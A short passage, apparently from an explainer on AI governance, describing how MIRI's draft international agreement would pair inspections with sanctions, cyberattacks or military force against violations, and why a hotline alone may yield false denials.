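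MIRI's draft agreement combines inspections with the threat of force. Countries that join could respond to violations with sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military action. Because an agreement's rules define a violation and its inspectors can look for one, a government is less likely to attack a harmless project. Without an agreement, a government that suspects a secret project can ask about it over the new hotline, but it may get a false denial, like the one Gorbachev gave about Soviet germ weapons.
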